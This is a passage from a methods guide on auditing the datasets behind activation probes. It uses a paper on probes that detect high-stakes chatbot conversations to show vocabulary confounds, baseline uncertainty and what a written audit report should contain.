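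*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes an unusually complete audit and repair of a dataset. McKenzie and colleagues wanted probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. When they asked GPT-4o for examples directly, the examples relied too much on particular words. They therefore had it write pairs of high- and low-stakes situations of similar length, then a user message for each situation, telling it to make the two messages as similar as possible. They also varied the language, length, tone and style of the messages.

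Next, they trained a classifier on word counts in the new data and removed messages dominated by its most predictive words, such as "minor" and "trivial". The paper reports that the classifier was 88.9% accurate on the training data, but not whether this was measured before or after the removal. If it was measured after, the repaired data still had a strong vocabulary cue. Otherwise, the paper has no score for the data that trained the probes.

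The list of predictive words gave useful warning of errors in the finished probe. "Emergency" was among the strongest predictors of high stakes, and the probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors. When the researchers deleted "emergency", the flag disappeared. "Minor" was on the low-stakes list, and the paper reports that phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes caused the probe to misclassify serious situations. These are individual cases from tests with hand-written prompts, so they don't show how often the words caused errors.

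The probes still generalised well overall, with a mean AUROC of about 0.92 on six external datasets, compared with over 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. The researchers also trained probes on one tone, language, length or style and tested them on the others, and found no significant effect on accuracy. That check covers the variables they deliberately varied, but not the vocabulary that caused the errors with "emergency".

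Devbunova's data still had a source confound after several rounds of repair. Running the metadata checks one last time would have found it in seconds.

*When Do Cheap Probes Predict Expensive Training?* (2026), which probes models of three-dimensional CT scans, reports its data audit in a separate section, independent of any probe. The audit covers class balance, the reliability of repeated measurements, and whether organ size alone predicts the answers. Predictions from size alone stayed near the baseline for most attributes, and the researchers flagged the exceptions instead of dropping them.

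### What a written audit should contain

The invented example would produce a report like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose, written before any probe score | Screen messages to a chatbot; the probe has to beat word counts by 0.10 |
| Version history | 1,000 prompts, reduced to 400 by matching on source and question mark |
| Variables | Source, length and format recorded; every prompt is an opening message |
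| Split unit and chance level | Single prompts; shuffled labels average 0.50 |
| Results on the final version | Source 0.50, question mark 0.50, word counts 0.72 (95% interval 0.67–0.77) |
| Sensitivity | 80% power at 0.57 for fixed scores and 0.60 for classifiers |
| Decisions | Source and question mark repaired; vocabulary kept as the floor; claim restricted to opening messages |
| Checks not run | Log-probability |

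The report should give each baseline score with the number of labelled texts used to obtain it. Lee and Kondor's word-count classifier for toxicity scored 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000.

The floor's uncertainty also matters. *Excess Separability* (2026) looked for signs that a model had trained on benchmark questions by subtracting an estimated baseline from a probe's result. Treating the baseline as exact gave a p-value of 0.0075. When the researchers re-estimated the baseline with eight random splits and included its variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and they withdrew the finding.

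A report should also include discarded analyses, because a researcher who tries five baselines and publishes only the weakest makes the probe look better than it is. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) fixed its methods and decision rules before analysing the test data, and reported all three of its estimators, including two it had abandoned during development.

The ten-item checklist in *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a paper on brain decoding, can serve as a model for the report's layout. For each item, it gives what to report, how to compute it and an example pass criterion. The paper presents these as proposals, not established standards. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) includes a useful extra column in its self-assessment for the limits that remain after each requirement.

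A reviewer should first ask which version of the dataset each number comes from, since the 88.9% above is hard to interpret without knowing this. The reviewer should then check whether the audit could have detected a confound large enough to matter. If it couldn't, the report should call the result "underpowered", as Hai and Li recommend, and shouldn't call the data clean. The reviewer should also ask who decided that a flagged word belonged to the concept, and whether that person had already seen the probe's score.

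Most of these questions are easier to settle if the researcher publishes the metadata table, the fold assignments and each text's baseline score. A reviewer can then add a column that the researcher didn't think of and test it in a few minutes.
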